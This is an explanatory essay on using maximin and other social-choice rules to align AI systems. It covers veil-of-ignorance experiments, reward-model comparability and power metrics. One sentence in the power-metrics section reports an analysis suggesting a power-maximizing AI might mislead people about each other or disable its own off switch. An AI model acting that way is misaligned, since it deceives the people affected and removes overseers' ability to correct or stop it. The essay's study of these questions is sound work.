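| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference | No significant difference |

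An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to make the choice. If half of the people who knew their field made it, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 percent of those behind the veil did. The large studies are the best guide to the size of the effect, because the estimate from study 1 is very imprecise (confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6).

The fifth study's result suggests that the wording mattered. The other studies described one option as collecting trees for "the players who are most disadvantaged". The fifth used neutral labels and showed only charts of the results. Weidinger and colleagues found no reliable effect on people's choices in that study, although the first study had found one with a similar number of participants.

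The researchers also investigated whether people chose out of fairness or caution. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness, equality or equity in a written explanation accounted for 51.2 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 percent for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5 percent for political views. Earlier research had found that people who dislike risk also tend to dislike inequality, but *Biases in choices about fairness* (2015) pointed out that this doesn't show they reason about the two in the same way.

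The figure for fairness probably overstates its influence. Participants explained their choice after making it and seeing the results, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally describe that as fair. The fourth study gives another reason to doubt the figure, because the veil still made people more likely to help the worst-off when they knew the other players were programs, to whom nobody could be unfair. Some participants may have been protecting themselves against getting a poor field, or applying a habit they learned with people.

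People behind the veil were also more likely to stand by a decision to help the worst-off. In study 2, 66 percent of those who would now lose by it chose it again, compared with 30 percent in the control condition. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that the veil changed anyone's values. In the control condition, people who had chosen to help the worst-off while on a poor field knew they would benefit. Many were probably acting out of self-interest, so they had reason to switch when they got a better field.

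The experiment also can't show that people want strict maximin, because it offered only two options. Someone who favors limited priority for the worse-off, or a guaranteed minimum, would also have chosen to help the disadvantaged. In the video-game version, the assistant mainly helped the two players with the poorer fields, not just the worst-off one. Weidinger and colleagues suggest adding hybrid principles to the options, since these did well in the earlier income experiments.

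There is also little evidence on whether the result holds outside Britain. The first three studies, which included about four-fifths of the participants, recruited only UK residents. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said that earlier veil experiments had taken place in India, Sweden and the United States, and that they would like theirs repeated in more regions and with other uses of AI. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* repeats the older income experiment with AI agents, so it can't show what people in other countries would choose.

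### From a game to a principle

The participants in these experiments still knew their nationality, religion and politics, and they were playing for small sums. People who would risk missing a £1.50 bonus in a tree-harvesting game might be more careful if the choice settled the rest of their lives and could leave them with the kind of intolerable outcome Rawls had in mind, so the results don't refute his argument. They don't refute Harsanyi's either, because he was describing what a rational person would choose, and real people may not choose rationally.

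A majority's choice doesn't make a rule right either, and Weidinger and colleagues accept that experiments can inform the moral question without settling it. Experiments can more directly test Rawls's psychological claim that people who do badly under a utilitarian rule will find it hard to accept. Among participants in study 2 who chose the largest harvest from behind the veil and then imagined moving from a good field to a poor one, only 29 percent would choose it again. This gives Rawls some support, but the participants had no guaranteed minimum, and people might accept a lower place more readily if they had one.

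## Can one person's utility be compared with another's?

In the tree-harvesting game, everyone could see who was worst off because some fields had fewer trees. A system that applies maximin to preferences or welfare has nothing so easy to count. It may store a 2 for Ann and a 5 for Ben, but Ann's lower number means she is worse off only if both numbers are on the same scale.

### What each rule needs to know

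We can find out which comparisons a rule relies on by transforming people's utilities and checking whether its choice changes. In the first example, plan B gives Ann, Ben and Cal 2, 9 and 12, and plan C gives them 3, 6 and 8. If we add 10 to Ann's utility under every plan, both totals rise by 10, so the sum rule still selects plan B. But maximin switches from plan C to plan B, because the lowest utilities are now 9 under plan B and 6 under plan C. If we instead replace every utility *u* with −1/*u*, the order from worst-off to best-off stays the same and maximin still selects plan C, but the sum rule switches from plan B to plan C.

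Sen introduced this way of studying rules in 1970. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) turned it into a set of invariance conditions. Each condition lists changes to the numbers that must not affect the ranking, because they don't change anything we can know about people. In the table, α is any constant, β is any positive multiplier, and φ is any increasing function. A subscript *i* means the constant, multiplier or function can differ from person to person.

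| Change that must not affect the ranking | What we can compare between people | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| φᵢ(u) | Nothing | Dictatorship |
| αᵢ + βu | Gains | The sum |
| φ(u) | Levels | Leximin |
| α + βu | Levels and gains | The sum, leximin and others |

The results in the last column also assume the Pareto condition and that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities in those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that if nothing is comparable, these assumptions leave only rules that always follow one particular person's preferences. If gains are comparable, adding anonymity leaves only the sum. If levels are comparable, two further conditions that the sum also satisfies help lead to leximin. d'Aspremont and Gevers conclude that the sum and leximin differ only in the information they use. They considered whether leximin might be easier to apply because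 it needs only levels, but doubted that one kind of comparison is much easier than the other once an observer can make any.

A guarantee that nobody falls below the baseline satisfies even the first condition, at least when outcomes are certain. Each option stays on the same side of Ann's baseline whatever increasing function we apply to her utilities. The guarantee avoids dictatorship because it only divides the options into acceptable and unacceptable ones, without ranking them all. All four original options were acceptable, so to choose between plans B and C, the system has to compare levels or gains, or use a bargaining formula that measures each person against their own alternatives.

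Using only people's rankings can produce very unequal results. d'Aspremont and Gevers's 2002 survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, describes three selfish people with equal claims to a cake. Suppose Ann can get 30, 20 or 10 percent, and Ben and Cal split the rest equally. Ann ranks these options from largest to smallest, and the others rank them the opposite way. The Borda count gives the options 2, 3 and 4 points, so it picks the one that gives Ann 10 percent. Majority voting picks the same option. An idealized reward model trained on these people's choices would too, since it ranks answers by the Borda count.

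Someone has to judge whether one person's utility level is higher than another's. Arrow called the source of these comparisons "extended sympathy", the ability to judge that it is better to be oneself in one situation than to be another person in a different one. Harsanyi and others thought people would agree on such judgments if they could set aside their own characteristics, but d'Aspremont and Gevers leave open whether they would. In practice, nearly everyone would agree that a starving person is worse off than a person with a cold. People are much less likely to agree about two people in ordinary circumstances, but maximin still requires a comparison, because a tiny difference in level can decide who gets priority.

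### Why learned rewards do not supply the comparison

A developer might hope to learn these levels from data, as RLHF learns a reward from people's choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, predicts the probability that someone prefers answer x to answer y from their rewards r(x) and r(y):

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change its predictions. This means we can't learn the right constant from choices between answers, however many we collect.

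This doesn't matter for a single reward model, because the best answer to a question stays the same. It does matter when a system takes the minimum over several models, as MaxMin-RLHF does. In the example below, group 1 prefers answer x by two points and group 2 prefers answer y by two points.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest | Group 2 plus 5 | New lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
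| y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Maximin picks y with the original scores and x after the addition. It switches once the added constant is greater than 1. Both versions of group 2's rewards imply that its members choose y about 88 percent of the time, so they fit the data equally well. The sum rule ranks the two answers equally in both cases, as expected when two groups have opposite preferences of the same strength. A trained model will always have some constant, but it depends on details such as the model's starting values, not on how well off anyone is.

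The constant can also vary from one prompt to the next. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a developer can shift the rewards by any function of the prompt without changing the model's predictions. The group that appears worst off could therefore change between prompts for no reason.

More data of the same kind wouldn't make rewards comparable between groups of people. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that rewards are comparable only between items that a chain of comparisons connects. If people have compared poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, the data can't show whether a poem scores higher than a program. Similarly, each group's choices connect its own rewards to one another, but nothing connects one group's rewards to the other's. Connecting them would require a judgment of extended sympathy, such as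 whether it is better to be a member of group 1 who gets x or a member of group 2 who gets y. Developers don't ask for these judgments when they collect preferences.

Learned rewards have a common unit of a kind, since a one-point gap predicts the same chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer in either group. They therefore fit the second row of the table of invariance conditions, where gains are comparable and levels are not, which suits the sum rule better than maximin. But the unit reflects how consistently people choose rather than how much the choice matters to them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that optimizing for preferences isn't welfare analysis without a separate reason to interpret the learned reward as welfare.

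Aouad and colleagues fix the constant by assuming an "outside option" that is worth 0 to every user. This doesn't affect how answers rank in their work on average utility, because a different zero would move every answer's average by the same amount. Under maximin, the assumption could determine the result. If the outside option is to get no answer, the assumption implies that someone who urgently needs medical advice and someone who is idly curious are equally well off without one.

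### Putting everyone on the same scale

A common way to make people's utilities comparable is to rescale them so that each person's worst option is 0 and their best is 1. Suppose a city is choosing how to carry out roadworks. Working noisily mildly annoys Ann but keeps a road open for the ambulance Ben needs to survive. Working quietly spares Ann but closes the road, so Ben dies. A compromise makes half the noise and gives Ben an even chance of dying. After rescaling, the noisy option gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, the quiet option gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, and the compromise gives each 0.5. Because the scale treats Ann's annoyance and Ben's death as equally bad, maximin picks the compromise, which exposes Ben to a 50 percent risk of death to spare Ann half of a mild annoyance.

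Another objection, from Arrow, is that adding an option everybody considers worst can change which option comes first. In the next example, R is such an option.

| Option | Ann, Ben | Rescaled without R | Rescaled with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.9 |
| Q | 6, 5 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.95 |
| S | 0, 10 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| R | −10, −90 | – | 0, 0 |

Adding R to the list switches the choice from Q to P under both maximin and the sum of the rescaled utilities, although nobody wants R and nothing else has changed. R is far worse for Ben than for Ann, so it stretches his scale more than hers and makes his loss under P look small.

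d’Aspremont and Gevers suggest that Arrow's objection loses its force if the scale always includes the worst outcome each person could imagine. That would also help with the roadworks, since noise is a tiny part of the distance between Ann's worst and best possible lives. But it assumes that everyone's worst life is equally bad and everyone's best equally good. Someone could defend that as a moral principle, but a reward model couldn't learn it from comparisons of chatbot answers, which don't include anyone's worst possible life.

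Some training methods rescale rewards automatically. One samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) shows that this removes the unknown constant for each prompt, but notes that it doesn't make rewards equal across sets of answers standardized separately. If a developer standardized each group's rewards in the earlier example, each group would score its favorite answer at 1 and the other at −1, and maximin would no longer prefer either. This removes the arbitrary choice between x and y, but it assumes that both groups are equally well off on average and have the same amount at stake.

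A developer could instead set everyone's zero at the baseline. *Transforming and Combining Rewards* does something similar by subtracting a reference answer's reward from each answer's reward. If a developer does this separately for each group, any constant added to a group's rewards cancels out. The rule then maximizes the smallest gain over the reference answer, so a group gets no extra priority for being badly served by that answer.

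The units are still open. In the two-person bargain, halving one person's numbers was enough to change which agreement maximin on gains picked.

A shared zero is even less informative if its position is arbitrary. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that it then gives no more information than having no comparisons at all. For example, we can divide Ann's utilities by 4, leave Ben's unchanged, and add 1 to both. We can then multiply Ann's by 4 and subtract 1 from both. Each step uses a shared constant and a separate unit for each person, but together they add 3 to Ann's utilities and nothing to Ben's. A baseline is more useful because it is a particular outcome, so we can't move it. A system can use it to tell who has gained and who has lost, and to calculate the Nash product, but not to find out who has gained least.

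### Measuring resources or power instead

Another approach is to compare people by something other than utility. Leben's cars compare chances of survival, which mean the same thing for everyone but leave out injuries and how good a person's life would be. Rawls used primary goods, such as income and legal rights, which officials can compare without knowing what anybody feels. He chose them partly because he thought people were responsible for their own aims and society should not try to equalize how satisfied they were.

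Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. If Ann uses a wheelchair and earns $30,000 while Ben can walk and earns $25,000, maximin on income gives priority to Ben, even if Ann's extra costs leave her able to do much less. Sen proposed measuring capabilities, meaning the activities and ways of living actually open to a person. Capabilities properly account for Ann's disability, but somebody has to decide which ones matter and how to weigh mobility against, say, education.

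Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tried to avoid such a list by measuring people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. The AI doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. For each possible goal *g*, it estimates V(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, allowing for mistakes and limited information. The person's power, in bits, is

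W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum is over all the person's possible goals. Someone who can choose freely between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, and someone who can choose among eight has 3. The parameter ζ is greater than 1, which rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in total, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Because probabilities can't be greater than 1, Heitzig and Potham say the measure avoids "utility monsters", people who would get so much utility from resources that the sum rule would give them everything.

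To combine people's power, the AI uses

U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η

with the sum now over people. Larger values of ξ give more priority to people with little power, and a value of η above 1 discourages large swings in power over time. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1. For a single choice without risk, this is limited priority with a = 2, applied to 2^W, which is roughly the number of options a person has. It isn't maximin, but it does protect a person's last real choice. If Ann and Ben have two certain options each, taking one from Ann makes the outcome worse even if Ben gets a million more. When both have many options, by contrast, the AI will take one from Ann if that gives Ben at least two.

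Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world with one robot and one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. With only one person, the test could not show how the formula divides power between people. Their theoretical analysis suggests that the AI would usually split resources equally between two people. It also suggests that the AI might mislead people about one another's behavior or disable its own off switch if that increased total power.

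Power is comparable across people, but it can be a poor guide to how well off they are. Someone who is certain to get the one life she wants, and could get no other, has 0 bits of power. A prisoner who can choose among 16 identical cells has 4 bits if each cell counts as a separate goal. The designers can avoid this by treating the cells as one goal, but then his measured power depends on how they list the goals. If they divided every outcome available to Ben into two that he could choose between, and didn't do the same for Ann, his power would rise by one bit in every situation. This added bit is an arbitrary constant, like those that make learned rewards hard to compare.

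### People who are costly to satisfy

Maximin on utility gives the most help to whoever is least satisfied, whatever the reason. Suppose Ann needs a $1,000 ramp to get into her home, and Cal is just as miserable without $1,000 worth of fine wine. Under maximin on utility, their claims are equal. Under a rule based on income, neither claim counts. Most people would want to help Ann first, and Sen's view supports them. He agreed with Rawls that people are responsible for their preferences, but not for a disability that makes it harder to turn goods into a decent life.

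The distinction is harder to apply when someone has little control over a preference, for example if Cal grew up with expensive wine or depends on alcohol. The opposite case is at least as worrying. A person who has been poor for years may have learned to expect little and be fairly content, so maximin on satisfaction would give priority to a dissatisfied millionaire. This is a good reason for a system to measure at least basic needs directly, even if it otherwise tries to satisfy preferences.

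### The incentive to report misery

If choices between answers can't show how well off people are, a system could ask them directly. But under maximin, people benefit from seeming worse off than they are. Suppose an AI has 12 hours to divide between Ann, who starts with a utility of 2, and Ben, who starts with 4, and each hour raises either person's utility by 1. If both are honest, Ann gets seven hours, Ben gets five, and both end up at 9. If Ben claims to start at 0, he gets seven hours and ends up at 11, while Ann ends up at 7. Ann can undo this by claiming to start at −2, but then Ben has a reason to claim an even lower number.

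Other rules encourage different lies. Under the sum rule, Ben would exaggerate how much each hour helps him. Under a rule that requires everyone's agreement, he would falsely claim that a plan harms him, so that others have to compensate him. Measuring income or health from records makes lying harder, though people can still hide money. An AI using Heitzig and Potham's measure wouldn't ask people what they wanted, so nobody could gain by lying about that, but someone might gain by pretending to be less capable.

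Kosoy recognized this problem in her proposal for a bargain among all users. She suggested giving each user an AI "lawyer" to make the best possible case for them. Users could then be honest with their lawyers, and skilled negotiators would have no advantage. She acknowledged that the result would still fall short of the ideal bargain.

A commenter replied that the lawyers would have the same reasons to lie as their clients. A lawyer could claim that an outcome its client would accept is worse than death, which would rule it out as an agreement. In the earlier bargain, person 1 gets x, person 2 gets 20 − 2x, and honest bargaining leads to 5 and 10. If person 1's lawyer claims that anything below 6 is worse than death, x must be at least 6. But if person 2's lawyer also claims that anything below 10 is worse than death, x can't be more than 5, so no agreement is possible and everyone dies,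 since death is the disagreement point. The commenter concluded that this risk could never be zero, because each lawyer would weigh it against the benefit of a bolder lie. If the real consequence of disagreement were milder and the lawyers knew it, they would lie more and agreements would fail more often.

Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and listed some alternatives. A less powerful AI might scan people's minds so that the main system could learn their values directly, or it might build a perfect lie detector, though she wondered whether the detector could catch people who deceive themselves. The designers could rule out the most blatant lies in advance. A procedure might also be designed to reward honesty, but most known procedures that do this use money, which doesn't seem applicable here, and there are many impossibility results for those that don't.

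She also suggested learning from what people did before the AI gave them a reason to lie, although she wasn't sure that such data would contain enough information. Choices alone would not be enough for maximin, because honest records of what Ann and Ben chose can show what each preferred but not which of them was worse off.

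## Who belongs on the list?

Even a perfect measure of utility wouldn't determine whose utilities an AI system should compare. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing and argues that designers have to answer it before a system can combine anyone's views. Voting can't settle the question, because somebody has to choose the first voters. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Maximin has the same limitation, because a system can't look for the list that is best for the worst-off person until somebody has decided who could be that person.

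The list matters under any rule, but under maximin a single entry can decide the outcome. Suppose one plan gives each of a thousand people a utility of 6 and another gives each of them 7. Both maximin and the sum rule pick the second plan. Now add Ann, who would have 5 under the first plan and 4 under the second. The second plan still has the higher total, by 999 points, but maximin switches to the first because the second plan's lowest utility is now 4, while the first plan's is 5. Adding a thousand copies of Ann doesn't change maximin's choice. Under the sum rule, those copies are just enough to put the first plan ahead, by 11,005 to 11,004. Under leximin, copies matter only for breaking ties.

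This indifference to numbers protects small groups. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) points out that the genocide of Indigenous peoples reduced the weight of their values in any count of what humanity wants. Maximin would give a few survivors the same priority as a few million. But it can also reward removing someone from the list. If Ann's utility is 2, Ben's is 5 and Cal's is 8, and the list consists of whoever is alive, Ann's death raises the minimum from 2 to 5. Designers can prevent this by listing everyone who is alive when the system makes its choice and giving death a very low utility.

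### From the operator to everyone affected

The shortest list contains only the person or company that runs the system. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals take account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, learns that it increases political polarization, and changes nothing. The model does what Mark asked but harms other people. If Mark is the only person on the list, maximin means doing what Mark wants.

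That may be acceptable for a system with little power. A commenter on evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller's post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) argued that an AI that helps run traffic lights can serve whoever bought it, and that only an AI with a huge influence on the future needs to reflect human values broadly. The law also protects outsiders to some extent, because the ban on killing people also covers programming a robot to kill them. But many harms are legal. Baum cites a finding that a self-driving car's energy efficiency per mile can vary by 13 percent depending on how it drives. A car that learned only from its passengers might drive fast and expose everyone else to more pollution.

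Miller's military example shows how much the possible lists can differ. The Pentagon buys an AI to advise a platoon. The AI learns its goals from a lieutenant and several sergeants, who have their own careers and families to think about. Its advice also affects the ordinary soldiers, a few hundred enemy fighters and a few thousand civilians, who are the largest group at risk but supply none of the data.

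Much of the data for a language model comes from annotators who compare answers. Developers can question them and check their work, which is a practical reason to start with them. But annotators may never use the answers they rate, so the answers hardly affect their welfare. A system that applied maximin to their ratings would give priority to whichever annotator was hardest to satisfy, who might be careless. It makes more sense to treat annotators' ratings as evidence of what other people need. Learning from users instead is also risky. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they quickly taught it to be obscene.

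The argument for listing everyone affected is that a system should count people when it decides whether to harm them. But almost everything affects somebody. If one company's AI improves its product, a competitor loses customers. Korinek and Balwit note that society accepts this kind of harm as long as consumers benefit and the companies obey the law. Under maximin, a system that listed the competitor's owner might have to lose on purpose if she was the poorer of the two owners.

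Korinek and Balwit also expect larger groups to agree on less. They therefore require a socially aligned system to respect only the rankings that society broadly agrees on, such as that saving lives is good, and leave other choices open. Maximin, by contrast, ranks every option even when the people on the list disagree about almost everything and reject the rule. A designer can limit this problem by choosing who is on the list based on what is at stake. For example, a writing assistant could mostly serve its user but take account of everyone when an answer might seriously hurt somebody.

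### Children, animals and AI systems

Standing can mean that a system takes account of someone's values or of their welfare. Baum is mainly concerned with values, but a good reason to ignore someone's values may not be a reason to ignore their welfare. Countries bar young children from voting because children lack the judgment to choose a government, but a car crash can still hurt them. Likewise, designers may not want a violent criminal to teach a car how to drive, but they can still make the car avoid hitting him.

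Ignoring children's values also has a drawback. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and younger people differ from their elders on some questions, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people. Parents can represent many of their children's interests, but probably not the views they don't share.

Animals have a strong claim to have their welfare counted. Robots already manage livestock in some places. Baum warns that robots that learned only from farm managers could worsen the treatment of animals, since they might lack even a human farmhand's sympathy. Robots that also learned from the animals might find ways to reduce the animals' suffering without reducing the food supply, though they might also conclude that they should free them.

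The main argument against listing animals is that we can't measure their welfare well enough. Nobody knows what it is like to be a cow, and scientists disagree about whether fish are sentient. Under the sum rule, a designer can allow for this doubt by giving animals less weight, but under maximin that can raise their priority. Suppose a person is at 5 and a cow is at 20 on a common scale. The person is the worst-off, but if the designer multiplies the cow's utility by one-tenth, it falls to 2 and the cow becomes the worst-off. A separate minimum standard for animals would avoid this, because no one would have to place cows and people on a single scale.

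If AI systems had standing, their makers could copy them until they outvoted all humans. Baum is reluctant to exclude them for that reason alone, and compares doing so to the white minority's exclusion of the black majority in apartheid South Africa. He also describes Yampolskiy's view that engineers shouldn't build machines that deserve standing. Maximin makes copying pointless, but someone could cheat more easily by building one AI that is miserable unless the main system does what that person wants. Designers therefore have more reason to be strict about which AI systems go on the list under maximin than under the sum rule.

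### When the entries are groups

Developers rarely have enough data to model each person separately. If they estimate a thousand people's utilities from a few comparisons each, the lowest estimate may belong to the person whose data was most misleading, not the person who is worst off. Pooling people into groups, as MaxMin-RLHF does, reduces such errors, but a group's average can be high even if one member is badly off.

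| Plan | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Lowest person | Lowest group average: Ann and Ben, Cal and Dee | Lowest group average: Ann and Cal, Ben and Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Maximin on individuals picks plan Q. If the developer groups Ann with Ben, maximin picks plan P, which leaves Ann at 1, because Ben's 9 makes up for her low utility. If the developer groups Ann with Cal instead, maximin picks plan Q again. The grouping changes the choice even though each person's utility under each plan stays the same. Baum compares this kind of effect to gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw electoral districts to help their party.

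With everyone in a single group, maximin maximizes average utility, and with each person in a separate group, it maximizes the utility of the worst-off person. The number of groups therefore affects how much protection the worst-off get. People also have a reason to ask for their own group. When a group splits in two, the worse-off half has an average no higher than the original group's, so its priority can rise but not fall.

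Grouping people by how the system affects them would work better than grouping them by age or nationality, because each group's average would be closer to its members' utilities. Developers could also look for members who are much worse off than the rest of their group. By relying on averages, they could still overlook someone with an unusual need, the kind of person maximin is supposed to protect.

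### People with extreme views

Whoever draws up the list has to decide what to do about people with very strange preferences. In Kosoy's bargain, nobody has to accept an outcome they consider worse than everyone's death. A user who would rather everyone die than anyone suffer might reject every future with people in it. Kosoy therefore suggested that the designers might have to filter out some outliers.

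A participant in the discussion thought that such people almost certainly exist, and that just one of them would prevent a sensible agreement. Baum's example of a thoughtful one is the philosopher David Benatar, who argues carefully that people should stop having children because creating a person can harm them but can't benefit them. The participant expected unusual moral views to be more common among highly intelligent and creative people, so a test of intelligence or reflection wouldn't exclude such people.

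The participant also couldn't find a principled rule for deciding whom to exclude. There may be several ways to remove whoever blocks an agreement. Suppose one user would rather die than live in a world where anyone eats meat, and another would rather die than live in a world that forbids it. Each could reach an agreement with everybody else, so removing either one solves the problem. Choosing whom to remove then means taking a side on whether people may eat meat. Ideas of who is unreasonable also change over time, as Baum notes about definitions of madness.

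Maximin on preferences has a similar weakness without any bargaining. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg imagines a man, Bob, who gives one option the highest possible utility and all the others the lowest. Suppose a system rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are, and then adds them up. With N options, Bob's favorite ends up about √N points above the rest. Someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half has a gap of only 2 points between the two halves. If there are 10²² options, Bob can outvote about 50 billion such people.

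Rescaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 would limit Bob to adding one point to an option's total under the sum rule, but under maximin it could give him complete control. Every option except his favorite would give him 0, so its lowest utility would be 0. His favorite would win unless it was somebody else's worst option. If a second person was just as single-minded about a different option, leximin would normally choose one of their two favorites.

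Measuring welfare avoids much of this trouble. Bob's welfare may be good even if he doesn't get the one thing he wants, and a system that measures it doesn't need to decide whether his wish is reasonable. But designers who measure welfare have to say what makes a life go well, a question many of them hoped to leave to the people on the list.

### Wishes about other people's lives

Some wishes are dangerous because of whom they concern. A critic asked Kosoy what would happen if a large group wanted the AI to simulate a particular person in order to punish them. She responded with the two-round bargain, which uses an operator that changes each person's utility function before the first round:

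(Dᵢu)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ of u(xᵢ, x′, y)

Here *u* is person *i*'s utility function, xᵢ is their own experiences, x₋ᵢ is the other users' experiences, and *y* is everything that nobody experiences directly. The operator replaces the other users' experiences with x′, the ones person *i* would most like them to have. Suppose Ann's utility is the quality of her own life plus 3 points if Ben suffers. The operator gives her the 3 points whatever happens to Ben, so she gains nothing in the first round from hurting him.

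Her real wish counts in the second round, but Ben can then refuse to be made worse off. The operator treats kind wishes the same way. If Ann wanted Ben to be happy, the first round would assume he was, and her concern would help him only in the second. Kosoy accepts this because she doesn't want majorities to control how other people live. She gives the example of a majority that is disgusted by gay sex and wants nobody to have it. She would rather put up with things she disapproves of, as long as they happen far from her.

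The critic's case becomes harder if one person's experience can include another's. Suppose Ann wants to experience every detail of Ben's suffering from the inside. Her experience would then contain something like a copy of Ben. If the AI treats the copy as part of Ann, the first round can grant her wish, and Ben can't undo it in the second. If the AI treats the copy as Ben, the copy gets what Ben wants, so Ann has to experience the happiness of someone she hates. Kosoy hoped a better theory would stop the AI from counting simulations of other users as part of Ann's wishes, but wasn't sure it could.

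Cederborg is mainly concerned that some negotiation rules reward people for wishing harm on others. One is Parliamentarian CEV, a version of Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. A delegate negotiates for each person, and all the delegates assume that if they can't agree, one randomly chosen person's wish will decide the outcome. Suppose there are a thousand people, and one of them, Bill, wants everyone else to suffer. If his wish would leave each of the others 1,000 points worse off, his one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen leaves them 1 point worse off on average, so each would give up as much as 1 point to make him choose something else. If his wish would leave them 5,000 points worse off, each would give up as much as 5, so Bill can demand more the crueler his wish is.

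Someone who only wants to help others cannot make such a threat. Cederborg compares two animal-rights activists, one who wants to protect animals and one who wants to punish people who eat meat. The second has far more power in the negotiation. One reply to Cederborg is that utilities should have a lower limit. If nobody could lose more than 1,000 points, Bill could never demand more than 1 point from each person. Cederborg answers that a powerful AI could still devise something much worse than any compromise Bill might offer, so a limit would have to be fairly tight to help.

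Kosoy's bargain removes this particular threat because its fallback doesn't depend on what Bill wants. Maximin on preferences limits Bill's power because it wouldn't push others below him, but it would still reward his hatred. Suppose ten other people could be at 8, which would leave Bill at 0 because he hates to see them happy, or all eleven could be at 5. Maximin on preferences picks the second option, which takes 3 points from each of the ten. Maximin on welfare would do this only if their happiness really made Bill's life go badly.

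Cederborg proposes that each person should have meaningful influence over which preferences *about her* the AI adopts. He considers this necessary but not sufficient for a safe AI. A clever AI that wanted to hurt someone could probably get around any other protection, so the preferences it adopts about her matter most to her.

He argues that no AI that simply does what a group wants can meet this condition. In his example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, while everybody else wants the AI to change him. Everyone feels equally strongly, disagrees about nothing else and has no views about personal freedom. An AI that follows the group would change Dave, but one that gives him influence over preferences about himself would leave him alone.

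Whether Dave is protected depends on which rule the AI follows. If each person scores 1 for getting their way and 0 for not getting it, the two options tie under maximin, because somebody scores 0 either way. Leximin breaks the tie in favor of the majority, and the sum rule also favors the majority. A requirement that nobody be made worse off protects Dave, provided the baseline is leaving him as he is. Cederborg would say that a system with this requirement doesn't really do what the group wants. His conclusion therefore depends partly on how he defines what the group wants, and it doesn't rule out every way of building an AI from everyone's wishes.

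His more important point is that a group's wishes can be bad for its members. If Gregg wanted to upload his mind to a computer and keep no living body, helping him would kill all his cells, but that wouldn't prove the AI had misunderstood him. In the same way, an AI can correctly follow a rule for combining people's wishes and still do terrible things to some of them.

One version of the condition would ignore any preference about a person unless it showed concern for her well-being or she approved of the AI considering it. This would exclude Bill's wish. But someone who wanted to change another person's religion for the good of her soul would claim to be concerned about her well-being, so the AI would have to judge whether that was true. It would also have to decide which preferences are about her. For example, a neighbor's wish to build a factory isn't about Ann, but it could affect her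 more than most wishes about her would.

### People whose existence depends on the choice

An AI system that shapes the future can affect who is born. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal would each have a utility of 5 under current policy. A new policy would raise them all to 9 and lead to the birth of Dee, who would have 4 and be glad to be alive. Under maximin on levels, the new policy is worse because the lowest utility falls from 5 to 4, even though every existing person would gain and Dee would have no complaint. A world with one person at 100 would also count as better than a world with a billion people at 99.

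The first result violates the Dominance Addition condition, under which a population doesn't get worse when everyone in it becomes better off and people with lives worth living join it. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* presents a proof by Gustaf Arrhenius that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy this condition together with three others. One of the three requires some equal population with very high welfare to be at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. The other two favor equality and improvements for everyone. Maximin satisfies all three but not Dominance Addition.

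Another of Arrhenius's proofs shows that every such ranking leads to at least one of six conclusions that most people would reject. Maximin avoids the best known, the Repugnant Conclusion, in which an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. But it leads to Extreme Priority, in which no number of new, very happy lives could make up for the worst-off person's life going from barely worth living to slightly worse than nothing. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the six conclusions into an AI while people disagree so much about them. He would let the system treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank, though it would still need a way to choose between them.

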